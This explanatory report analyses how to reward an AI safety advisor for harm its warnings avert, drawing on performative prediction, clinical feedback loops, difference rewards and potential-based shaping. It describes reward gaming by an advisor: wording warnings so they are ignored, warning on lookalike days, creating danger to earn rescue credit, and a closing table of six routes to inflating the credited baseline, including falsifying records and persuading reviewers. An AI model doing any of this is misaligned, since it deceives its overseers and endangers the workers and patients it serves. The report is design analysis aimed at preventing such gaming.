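# Rewarding an AI Advisor for Harms Its Warnings Averted

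## Why a warning that works looks like a false alarm

An AI advisor watches for some harm and alerts people when the danger seems high. Hospitals use such systems to catch sepsis early, and school districts use them to find pupils who may drop out. In this report, the *advisor* is the AI system that decides whether to warn and learns from the resulting reward. The *overseer* is the person or institution that sets the reward.

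An *outcome-matching reward* gives the advisor credit when a warning is followed by harm or silence is followed by an uneventful day, and no credit otherwise. This works for a rain forecast because the forecast has no effect on the rain. But a warning about a loose scaffold can prevent the injury it warns of. If the foreman responds by clearing the scaffold and nobody gets hurt, the log shows a warning followed by no harm, so the advisor gets no credit.

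### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome it predicted. He thought this ruined economic forecasting altogether. Machine learning researchers now use the term *performative prediction* for a forecast that influences its own target. Such a forecast can make itself come true, as a content recommendation can, or make itself false, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere. A good safety warning is like the traffic forecast, because people who heed it prevent the harm it predicted.

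In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave Morgenstern a partial answer. If people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will still come true after it is published. If the reaction jumps, there may be no such forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing keeps infections low. A forecast of many infections then leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many, so any single probability the forecaster publishes will be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a forecaster who supplies both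 can misreport them to influence which action people take.

### A year of 1,000 site-days

Suppose an advisor watches a group of industrial sites for 1,000 site-days a year, where a site-day is one site watched for one day. On 100 of those site-days something is badly wrong, and the chance of an accident is 0.40 without a warning and 0.10 with one. The other 900 are quiet, with a 0.01 chance of an accident either way. When crews respond to a warning, they stop work and inspect, and each response counts as a loss equal to 0.05 of an accident. On the overseer's instruments, 100 of the 900 quiet site-days look dangerous, but the advisor can tell that they aren't.

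Suppose the advisor warns on all 100 dangerous days and no others. Crews respond each time, but accidents still happen on about 10 of those days. Nothing goes wrong on the other 90, so 90 of the 100 correct warnings look like false alarms in the log. Without the warnings, there would have been 40 accidents on those 100 days, so the warnings averted 30. Subtracting the burden of the 100 responses, equivalent to 5 accidents, leaves a net benefit equivalent to averting 25 accidents that year.

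| Expected over 1,000 site-days | Advisor never warns | Advisor warns on the 100 dangerous days |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents on dangerous days | 40 | 10 |
| Accidents on quiet days | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of responses, in accidents | 0 | 5 |
| Total harm | 49 | 24 |
| Days on which signal and outcome match | 951 | 901 |

An outcome-matching reward is based on the bottom row. On a dangerous day, a heeded warning matches the outcome one time in ten, while silence matches it six times in ten. Training on this reward pushes the advisor towards saying nothing, and the sites have 30 more accidents a year as a result.

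An overseer might notice the silence and try to reward warnings more generously. Suppose a warning earns 1 if an accident follows and loses 0.25 if nothing happens, while silence earns zero. If the crew heeds a warning on a dangerous day, the chance of an accident falls to 0.10 and the advisor earns 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25, or −0.125 on average. If the crew ignores the warning, the chance stays at 0.40 and the advisor earns 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.25, or +0.25 on average. So the advisor does best by warning people who won't listen, or by wording its warnings so that people ignore them. Changing the 0.25 penalty doesn't fix this, because as long as a warning earns more when an accident follows, the advisor earns more when its warning is ignored.

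Asking for probabilities instead of alarms has a different defect. Suppose crews take more precautions when the forecast is higher, so that the chance of an accident on a dangerous day falls linearly from 0.40 at a forecast of zero to 0.10 at a forecast of 0.40. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance of an accident is about 0.23. Crews who hear 0.23 take a little over half the precautions they would take at 0.40, and the 100 dangerous days produce 23 accidents instead of 10. The 0.40 forecast correctly gives the chance of an accident if nobody takes precautions, but in the records it looks like a fourfold exaggeration.

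Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, reach the same result using a story in which gamblers bet on which pneumonia patients will die. Once doctors use the bets to guide treatment, the gamblers can stay accurate only by predicting a middling risk for some patients, who then receive middling care. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a learner can always find forecasts that pass strict tests of validity even though they influence events. It also notes that these tests measure only how well predictions match outcomes, not what could be gained by steering the outcomes.

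In a post on the Alignment Forum about AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi and Johannes argue that scoring such a system on accuracy gives it an incentive to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. The system could not learn to do this directly from historical training data, which contain no cases in which its own forecast changed the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests the behaviour could emerge through generalisation, when a model trained on old records is deployed where it knows it has influence. These are arguments about what might happen, with no experiment to support them. But an advisor that learns from the outcomes of its own live warnings would not need to generalise in this way, because its reward already reflects the effect of people heeding it.

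### The same effect in hospitals

Medicine has the longest experience with such warnings. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that clinicians who respond to a model's predictions change the outcomes later used to judge it. The better the model and the treatment, the faster the model's accuracy appears to decline. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes finds fewer such falls than the model predicted and concludes that it overestimates risk. Clinicians may then stop trusting it.

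In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians treating more of the patients flagged by a published model that uses health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured performance dropped sharply, although the model had not changed. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 distorted the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) by about 40% and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts followed by the event) by about 65%.

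The site-days show much the same pattern. If crews had not acted on the advisor's warnings, accidents would have followed 40 of 100. When crews heed them, accidents follow 10 of 100, a fall of 75%. Sensitivity drops from 40 out of 49 accidents to 10 out of 19, a fall of about 36%. The share of unwarned days that pass without an accident stays at 0.99. Ansari and colleagues derive the stability of this share as a general result for models that affect care only through their alerts. An alert that was never sent changed nothing, so the advisor's record on unwarned days is accurate and all the distortion comes from the days when it gave a warning.

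*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that if the interventions worked, a model retrained on the new records can underestimate the danger to future patients who may not get them. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), their mortality model lost between 9 and 39 percent of its specificity after retraining. Specificity is the share of safe patients whom a model correctly leaves alone, so this loss meant more false alarms rather than missed warnings. The University of Michigan's account of the same study, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, adds that a model that prevents sepsis also spoils the data for any later model that predicts death, since sepsis can lead to death.

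All of these figures come from simulations. A ward probably couldn't get better ones from its own records, because a hospital that acts on every alert has no record of how the flagged patients would have done without treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, turned the point into a theorem. Suppose a model fits the historical data perfectly, and its predictions still match the observed rates after doctors begin using it to decide on treatment. Then either the doctors changed nothing, or they changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Their proof covers a simple setting in which doctors treat the patients with the best prospects, but the reasoning is easy to carry over. A forecast of 0.40 for dangerous site-days can stay accurate only if 40% of those days go on producing accidents.

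The same paper shows that a model can cause harm and still score well. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives transplant patients with failing lungs under a 10% chance of survival, so doctors deny them the machine that might have saved them, and their deaths make the rating look accurate.

Schools show a milder version, in which accurate warnings change little. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating so they can help those with poor chances, and therefore hope the forecasts for those pupils turn out wrong. Wisconsin ran a system like this from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did in response. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023)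 evaluated the system on nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They question whether individual predictions add much where inequality drives the outcomes, and say their argument holds even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective interventions exist. A reward for matching outcomes would still rate accurate scores highly if nobody used them.

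### Two outcomes, of which one happens

Statisticians deal with this by giving every case two outcomes. The *warned outcome*, written Y(1), is the harm that occurs in a case if the advisor issues the warning, including whatever people do or fail to do about it. The *unwarned outcome*, Y(0), is the harm that would occur in the same case if the advisor did not issue it. For the site-days each is 1 if there is an accident and 0 if there is none. The *averted harm* is the difference, Y(0) − Y(1). If W is 1 on days with a warning and 0 on days without, then the harm that goes into the log is

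Y = W · Y(1) + (1 − W) · Y(0).

Zezulka and Genin write the same equation with the decision to treat in place of the warning. Whatever the value of W, the equation multiplies one of the two outcomes by zero, and that outcome never enters the log. On a day with a warning, a camera on every scaffold would record Y(1) in detail but not Y(0), because the same day can't be repeated without the warning.

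If warnings never cause accidents, about 30 of the 90 apparent false alarms came on days that would have had an accident without the warning. The other 60 or so came on days that would have been uneventful anyway. These estimates rely on probabilities given in the example, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Even with the probabilities, the overseer couldn't tell from the log which 30 days would have had an accident.

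Mistaking a patient's risk under usual care for their risk without it can be dangerous. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) discuss a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Their risk was low probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively, and a doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have withdrawn that treatment. The model had estimated Y under usual care, but the doctor needed Y(0), the outcome without that care. Zezulka and Genin similarly object that "high risk" can mean high risk whatever anyone does or high risk unless someone steps in. A warning worth rewarding is nearly always about the second kind of risk.

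### Paying for the difference

The overseer would like to pay the advisor for averted harm, and can see only half of it. The repair is to put an estimate in place of the missing half. Call the overseer's estimate of the unwarned outcome the *counterfactual baseline*, b. With c for the cost of the response, a warning earns

R = b − Y(1) − c,

and silence earns nothing. In words, the advisor receives the harm the overseer estimates would have happened without the warning, less the harm that did happen, less the cost of responding.

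With b set at the correct 0.40 on the dangerous days, the formula gives each of the 90 uneventful warnings a reward of 0.40 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.35. Each of the 10 warnings followed by an accident gets 0.40 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.65. The total is 31.5 − 6.5 = 25, which equals the net benefit to the sites. On a quiet day, when b is 0.01, a warning loses 0.05 on average, so the advisor has no incentive to issue unnecessary warnings.

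All of this depends on b being right, under conditions that limit what it may depend on. It is also the one term the advisor might raise without making anybody safer, which is *baseline inflation*. Overseers have four main ways to arrive at b:

- **Random withholding:** the overseer suppresses a small random share of the warnings the advisor wanted to send and records what happens in those cases.
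- **Past records:** the overseer looks up how similar cases turned out when nobody issued a warning.
- **Causal models and simulators:** the overseer builds a model of how accidents come about and runs the case again with the warning removed.
- **Expert review:** people who know the field examine the case afterwards and judge what would have happened without the warning.

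## The reward formula and what the baseline may depend on

Whether the formula R = b − Y(1) − c favours the right warnings depends on which outcomes the overseer can see. If the overseer sees the harm on every site-day, warned or not, it barely needs a baseline. If it sees harm only where the advisor warned, the incentives depend heavily on b.

### When the overseer sees every outcome

Suppose the overseer subtracts from the advisor's reward all the harm that happens, on both warned and unwarned days, plus the cost of the responses. The advisor's expected reward for the year is then −49 if it never warns and −24 if it warns on the 100 dangerous days. The difference of 25 is the net benefit of the warnings, and nobody has to work out which accidents they prevented.

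Adding a baseline changes none of this, provided the advisor can't affect it. Let the overseer pay b − Y − c on days with a warning and b − Y on days without one. Then for any policy,

expected pay = expected baseline − expected harm and response costs.

If the expected baseline is the same for every policy, it adds the same amount to each policy's expected reward and doesn't change their ranking. With b = 0.049 accidents a day, the average harm when the advisor never warns, the silent advisor's expected reward is 0 and the other advisor's is 25. With an absurdly high b of 5 accidents a day, their expected rewards are 4,951 and 4,976, and the gap is still 25.

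So nothing the advisor does may change the baseline's expected value (the *independence condition*). The overseer can let b vary with the weather, the age of the scaffolding or the behaviour of other advisors, as long as this advisor has no influence on them, but not with whether the advisor warned, how it worded the warning, or what it wrote in the morning's risk report. If an alarming report added 0.10 to each day's baseline, the advisor could earn an extra 100 over the year without preventing any accidents.

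### Less noise and fairer credit

An overseer in this easy position might still want a baseline, because it speeds up learning. In *policy-gradient learning*, a standard way to train such systems, the algorithm tries an action, observes the reward r, and makes that action more or less likely in proportion. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), each update is r · ∇log π(a), where ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's adjustable settings. Subtracting b turns this into (r − b) · ∇log π(a). On average the extra term contributes

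−b · Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b · ∇Σ π(a) = −b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one.

The baseline does change the individual updates, usually for the better. Weaver (2013) showed in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a constant baseline affects the variance of the updates without biasing them, and that the best constant is close to the long-run average reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the exact optimum for a given input, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of ∇log π(a).

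Suppose an advisor currently warns on half of the dangerous days, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of warning. Its average reward on those days is −0.15 when it warns and −0.40 when it doesn't, or −0.275 overall. The average update is 0.0625 in favour of warning, with or without a baseline. But the variance of the updates is about 0.060 without a baseline and 0.041 with b = −0.275, so the advisor needs about a third less data to learn the same thing.

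Accidents on other site-days are a bigger source of noise. Suppose the overseer rewards each decision according to the year's total harm across all 1,000 site-days. A warning on one dangerous day reduces that total by 0.25 on average. If accidents on different days are independent, the total also varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.2, even when the advisor does everything right. The advisor would struggle to tell whether a lower total came from its warning or from luck. If the overseer subtracts the harm on the other 999 days, only the chance variation on the day of the decision remains, with a standard deviation of 0.3 after a warning and about 0.5 after silence.

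Researchers who train many agents at once have used this subtraction since the late 1990s under the name *difference rewards*. Each agent receives the group's result minus what the group would have achieved if that agent had taken a default action instead. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, gives the general form as G(z) − D, where G(z) is the group's result from the joint actions z and D is any quantity that depends only on the other agents. For any such D, an agent that raises its own reward also raises G. The choice of D determines how easily the agent can learn, which Wolpert et al. measure by how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own move compared with everyone else's.

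Researchers compared the difference reward with a reward based on the group result in a packing problem, where 20 agents each choose a bin for one item and the group tries to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents rewarded for the group result used an average of 7.84 bins, and agents given the difference reward used 3.32. Both rewards were aligned with the goal, so the gap came from how much each agent could learn. The default action also affects how much an agent can learn. In another of their problems, replacing an agent's choice with "choose nothing", as the Groves mechanism in economics does, worked much worse than replacing it with "choose everything". For an advisor, the natural default is silence, which makes the difference reward the averted harm minus the cost of the response.

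A difference reward normally requires a simulator that can replay events with one action changed. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) replaces the simulator with a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the group's future reward from all the agents' actions. Its algorithm, COMA, holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's predictions over the actions the agent could have taken. It then subtracts that average from the prediction for the action the agent took. The average meets the independence condition because, although it depends on the agent's policy, it doesn't depend on which action the agent took on this occasion. Its expected contribution to the update is therefore zero, as in the derivation above.

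COMA beat other methods of its type at controlling units in the game StarCraft, and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the canonical example of a counterfactual baseline. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that COMA computes a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about b in the warning formula. A wrong baseline in a policy gradient makes training take longer, but it can do much more harm to an overseer who can see only the warned outcomes.

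### When the overseer sees only warned outcomes

Many overseers can't penalize the advisor for all the harm. An inspectorate may hear what happened only at the sites its advisor flagged, and a hospital regulator may have follow-up data only on patients who had the operation. The reward for silence then has to be a fixed amount, such as the zero in the warning formula. Because the advisor receives b only when it warns, the level of b affects its choices even if it can't change b. It would warn every day of the year if b were 5, and never if b were 0, because every warning would then lower its reward.

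*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation for hospitals. A regulator chooses a formula for scoring a hospital, and the hospital then treats whichever patients maximise its score. The regulator sees outcomes only for treated patients. The paper measures each formula by its *regret*, the welfare lost compared with the best treatment policy the hospital could have followed. Its three main formulas carry over directly when warnings replace treatments and harm replaces health.

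The most common formula in practice is the average outcome among treated patients, and its regret has no upper limit. A hospital scored this way turns away very ill patients who would gain most from surgery, because many of them die even with it. This appears to have happened after New York published hospitals' death rates. The hospital may also operate on healthy patients whom surgery harms slightly, because they do well anyway. An advisor judged by the accident rate on warned days has the same incentive. The accident rate is 0.10 on dangerous days and 0.01 on quiet ones, so if the advisor has to warn at all, it will warn on quiet days.

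Subtracting the untreated outcome fixes part of this. If the regulator pays the average effect of treatment on those treated, the hospital no longer gains from treating people whom treatment harms. But it will treat only the kind of patient who benefits most, since treating anyone else lowers the average. The regret can be as large as the total benefit treatment could have provided. In the site-day example, the average net benefit is 0.25 whether the advisor sends one warning on one dangerous day or 100 warnings on 100 dangerous days, so it has no reason to send the other 99. If one day were slightly more dangerous than the rest, the advisor would have a reason to warn only on that day.

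Paying the total effect instead of the average removes the problem. The hospital's score is the sum over treated patients of the outcome minus the estimated untreated outcome, and its regret is zero if the estimate is unbiased. The derivation is short. Let x stand for everything the overseer knows about a case, and suppose for now that the advisor knows nothing more. Write μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) for the average unwarned and warned harm in cases of kind x. Because the advisor can't distinguish between cases of the same kind, the ones it warns about are an average sample of that kind, and a warning earns on average

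b(x) − μ₁(x) − c = μ₀(x) − μ₁(x) − c

whenever b(x) is right on average. This is the net harm that the warning averts. Summed over all the warnings, the advisor's pay equals its net benefit, so the policy that maximises one maximises the other. It remains true if the overseer caps the number of warnings, and b can be badly wrong about an individual day as long as the errors cancel within each kind.

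If two advisors are equally skilful, the one that watches more sites, or sites where danger is easier to remove, will have the higher total score. Wang and colleagues show that a regulator can multiply each case by any positive weight that depends only on x. This lets the regulator score hospitals as if they all served the same population, without changing which patients an unconstrained hospital wants to treat. But the weights would affect an advisor with a limited number of warnings, because it would favour the kinds of case that have larger weights.

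### Why some estimate is unavoidable

Wang and colleagues prove that no formula using only the warned outcomes can remove the need for counterfactuals. Two groups of sites could look identical in every case the overseer sees, with 100 warnings leading to 10 accidents in each. Without a warning, the chance of an accident would have been 0.40 in the first group and 0.10 in the second. A formula that uses only the warned outcomes gives the same reward in both groups for any policy, so an advisor maximising it could behave the same way in both. But the best policy is to warn in the first group, where the warnings avert 30 accidents, and stay silent in the second, where they avert none and waste responses worth 5 accidents.

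The general proof gets unlimited regret by making the untreated outcome in the second world so good that treatment does enormous damage. An accident on one site-day counts as at most 1, so the loss on the site-days is limited, but the choice between the two groups is just as impossible. The proof also assumes that the formula leads the hospital to treat somebody in at least one possible world. It therefore doesn't apply to a formula that always produces silence, though such a formula would never avert any harm.

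The overseer can solve this problem only by getting information about the unwarned outcome from another source. This could be a direct estimate or an assumption that links the two outcomes, for example that cases with more harm after a warning would also have had more harm without one. If the overseer relies on an assumption, the advisor's incentives are sound only to the extent that the assumption holds.

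### What the advisor knows and the estimate leaves out

The zero-regret result assumed that the advisor knows nothing about a case beyond what the overseer knows. An AI advisor would often know more, and this *information gap* is a large part of why anyone would deploy one. In the running example, 200 site-days look dangerous on the overseer's instruments, but the advisor can tell that 100 of them are harmless.

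The overseer can't separate the two kinds, so its best unbiased estimate for a dangerous-looking day is their average, (0.40 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.205. This is correct for the 200 days as a group. For a single warning, the reward comes to:

| | Truly dangerous day | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Credited baseline b | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Chance of an accident after a warning | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cost of the response | 0.05 | 0.05 |
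| Expected reward | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Harm averted, less the cost | 0.25 | −0.05 |

If the advisor may send only 100 warnings a year, it will send all of them on lookalike days, because that earns it 14.5 and warning on the truly dangerous days would earn it only 5.5. The warnings on lookalike days avert no accidents and cost the sites 5, whereas warnings on the dangerous days would have averted 30 accidents. The overseer's records would also make the useless advisor look better than the useful one. About 20.5 accidents were expected after its 100 warnings and only one happened, so it would seem to have averted nearly 20, while the useful advisor would seem to have averted about 10.

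Without the cap, the damage is smaller. Both kinds of warning earn a positive reward, so the advisor warns on all 200 days, averts the 30 accidents and wastes 100 responses. The net benefit is 20 instead of 25.

The overseer can't fix this by choosing a different value of b, because b cancels out when the advisor compares two cases that share a baseline. The advisor then prefers the case with less harm after a warning. It earns 0.09 more on a lookalike than on a dangerous day, whatever the value of b. So within any group of cases that the overseer can't tell apart, the reward works like the average treated outcome, which has the worst regret of the three formulas. The advisor inflates its credited baseline by picking the days on which an honest estimate is too high, without lying or tampering with the estimate.

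Wang and colleagues bound the loss. Let δ be the average distance, over all cases, between the untreated outcome the regulator would predict and the one the hospital would predict with its extra knowledge. Any policy's pay can differ from its true value by at most δ per case. In the worst case, the best policy gets δ too little and some bad policy gets δ too much, so the hospital may choose a policy up to 2δ worse than the best. They also construct a case where the loss comes arbitrarily close to δ, so the bound couldn't be much tighter. In that case, the hospital knows which half of its patients would deteriorate without treatment, but it treats the half who would do fine without it, because they have better outcomes afterwards.

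The overseer's estimate is off by 0.195 on each of the 200 dangerous-looking site-days and correct on the other 800, so δ = 0.039 and the bound is 0.078 per site-day, or 78 accidents a year. The actual regret under the cap is 30 accidents, since the sites end up 5 worse off when they could have been 25 better off. The bound offers little reassurance here, because the sites would have fewer than 78 accidents with no advisor at all.

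### When the advisor's silences set the baseline

All of this assumes that the overseer got 0.205 from an outside source. The overseer could instead estimate b from the dangerous-looking days in the same year when the advisor stayed silent, if somebody records those days. The advisor then chooses which days go into the estimate. If it warns on the 100 lookalikes and stays silent on the 100 truly dangerous days, the baseline becomes 0.40, the accident rate on the dangerous days without a warning, and each useless warning earns 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.34. If it warns on the dangerous days instead, the baseline falls to 0.01, the accident rate on the lookalikes, and each useful warning earns 0.01 − 0.10 − 0.05 = −0.14.

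Over 100 warnings, the useless policy earns 34 and the useful one loses 14. The gap was 9 with the outside estimate and is now 48, because the advisor's choices now affect the baseline too. Wang and colleagues can still bound the regret, but only with a larger measure of the gap. Their bound is twice the average, across patients, of the greatest difference the hospital's private knowledge could make to the untreated outcome. For the site-days, the bound is 156 accidents a year.

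### Horses, stroke patients and the wrong kind of detail

Wang and colleagues also applied their formulas to two medical datasets. One has 300 cases of colic in horses, some of which had surgery. The other has 7,264 patients from a large stroke trial, where the choice was between aspirin alone and aspirin with a high dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset to predict every case's outcome with and without treatment, then worked out which cases a score-maximising hospital would treat. In the fitted models, surgery helped 62 horses and heparin helped 1,360 stroke patients.

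| What the regulator pays for | Horses: welfare gain | Horses: share treated | Stroke: welfare gain | Stroke: share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | 0.000 | 19% | 0.000 | 0.01% |
| Average effect | 0.008 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.01% |
| Total effect, baseline uses all features | 0.148 | 24% | 0.025 | 19% |
| Total effect, same baseline for every case | 0.100 | 62% | −0.049 | 48% |
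| Total effect, baseline by age (and sex, for stroke) | 0.100 | 62% | −0.064 | 50% |

Gains are per case, relative to treating nobody, and regret is the shortfall from the gain in the third row. The first three rows agree with the theory. Under either average, the hospital does almost no good, and in the stroke data it treats roughly one patient in ten thousand.

The last two rows are more worrying. With one baseline for every stroke patient, the total-effect formula leads the hospital to give heparin to about half of them, and they end up worse off than if nobody had received it. Letting the baseline depend on age and sex raises the regret from 0.074 to 0.089. For the horses, adding age made no difference. When Wang and colleagues tried features one at a time, several others also gave worse results than using none. They compare this with a known problem in causal inference, where adjusting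 for more variables can increase the bias if an important one is still missing. They also question the US government's practice of scoring organ procurement organisations on transplant rates broken down by age.

The site-days example shows how extra detail in the baseline can backfire. Suppose the overseer has no instruments and credits every warning with 0.049, the average over all 1,000 days. A warning then earns 0.049 − 0.10 − 0.05 = −0.101 on a dangerous day and −0.011 on a quiet day, so the advisor stays silent and the sites are no better or worse off. If the overseer has its instruments, the baseline rises to 0.205 on the dangerous-looking days, the advisor uses its 100 warnings on lookalikes, and the sites lose 5. The new baseline is more accurate by any ordinary measure, and δ falls from about 0.070 to 0.039. But the regret rises from 25 to 30, because the better estimate gives the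 advisor a positive reward for warning in a group where it can choose which days to warn on. Without the cap, the instruments would have raised the net benefit from 0 to 20. An overseer therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the estimate alone whether extra detail will help or hurt.

Adding enough detail to the baseline does eventually reduce the regret. In the stroke data, the regret fell sharply once the baseline used somewhat less than half of the features, starting with the most informative, and in the horse data it was close to zero after only a few. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both findings rest on outcomes supplied by fitted models. Nobody can check from the horse records how an untreated horse would have fared with surgery. The stroke treatments were at least randomised, but the model explained only about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. No real hospital responded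 to any of these formulas, so the results show what a perfect score-maximiser would do. A trained AI advisor might behave more like that than a hospital does.

### Paying for rescues from danger the advisor created

So far, each site-day has been separate from the others, with its danger set before the advisor acts. But many advisors would do more than warn. Suppose this one also helps plan the work and schedules a heavy lift above an occupied scaffold, raising the chance of an accident from 0.01 to 0.40. It then warns the crew, they respond, and the chance falls to 0.10. The overseer correctly judges that an accident was 40% likely without the warning and gives an average reward of 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25.

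If the advisor does this on 100 quiet days, it earns 25, the same as an honest advisor earns for warning on 100 dangerous ones. The sites have 9 extra accidents and responses worth another 5. The estimate is right every time, but it still breaks the independence condition, because the danger when the advisor gives the warning depends on what it did that morning.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same problem when they trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it could collect the reward each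 time it rode towards the goal and then ride away without being punished.

Klassen gives a miniature version in which a rider loses 1 for every step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. If the overseer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back then gains 1 each time, so a rider who does it for long enough will earn more than the 100 at the goal. If the overseer also takes away 3 for each step back, going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

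Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a general rule in 1999. Give every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. They proved that this *potential-based shaping* never changes which policies are best. The reason is that the terms cancel in pairs. Over T steps the discounted additions sum to

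γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the final potential is zero, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

If the advisor's potential is minus the current danger, scheduling the heavy lift lowers its reward by 0.39, the warning restores 0.30, and clearing the site afterwards restores the remaining 0.09. These changes cancel, leaving only the 0.05 deduction for the response and the penalty for any accident that happened along the way.

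The remainder −Φ(s₀) is a counterfactual baseline. It is the danger at the start, before the advisor did anything. If the ordinary reward charges for all harm and response costs, the advisor's total with shaping is

initial danger − harm that happened − response costs,

which is the warning formula with b fixed at the start. Manufactured danger can't enter it. But the shaping on its own gives no reason to prevent anything, since it adds the same amount whatever the advisor does. The incentive to warn comes from the charge for harm, and the overseer has to see all the harm to make that charge.

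*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of the theorem, that an agent earns no shaping reward by going round in a loop. With γ = 0.99, an advisor that moves a site from a danger of 0.40 to 0.10 and back collects about 0.008. It would collect the same amount by leaving the site at 0.40 for two steps, so the loop gives it no advantage. The paper also gives the theorem's converse. If an overseer knows nothing else about the problem, potentials are essentially the only way to add rewards for individual steps and be sure that the best policies stay the same.

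The potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any potential function, even one that changes during training. A bad one only slows learning. This makes the shaping reward unusually hard to inflate. An advisor that persuades the overseer to overstate the danger halfway through a job loses reward for the apparent rise and gets the same amount back later. This works only if the overseer uses the same number for a state when the advisor enters it and when it leaves. If the overseer revises the estimate in between and doesn't add or subtract the change from the reward, the advisor can again gain reward by exaggerating the danger.

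*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in every final state, or the leftover term will differ from one ending to another. An overseer who totals the reward at the end of each shift and includes the final danger level would reward the advisor for how safe the site looks at that moment, as well as for accidents avoided.

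The overseer also has to notice each rise in danger when it happens. If it starts measuring danger only when a warning arrives, it never deducts the rise caused by the morning's heavy lift, yet it still rewards the advisor for averting the harm.

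## How an advisor can make a danger look greater than it was

Under the warning formula, R = b − Y(1) − c, a pointless warning on a quiet day earns a positive reward on average once the credited baseline exceeds 0.06, which is the 0.01 chance of an accident plus the 0.05 deducted for the response. The correct baseline is 0.01, so the advisor only has to raise it by a little more than 0.05. If it can do that on all 900 quiet days, it has a reason to warn on every one. Those warnings would avert nothing, and responding to them would be as bad as 45 accidents, while the useful warnings avert only 30.

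### Six routes to a higher baseline

| Route | What raises the credited baseline | What the advisor must control |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating the danger | Alarming text that the estimator reads | Its own reports |
| Choosing overrated cases | Warning on days when b happens to be too high | Only the decision to warn |
| Shaping the records | Readings or past cases that feed the estimate | Sensors, logs or the choice of comparison cases |
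| Causing or preserving danger | A real rise in the unwarned outcome | Work plans, repairs or the timing of warnings |
| Making people dependent | Crews who stop checking for themselves | A long run of reliable warnings |
| Altering the estimator or persuading the reviewer | A different method or a changed mind | Software, the choice of method or a reviewer's attention |

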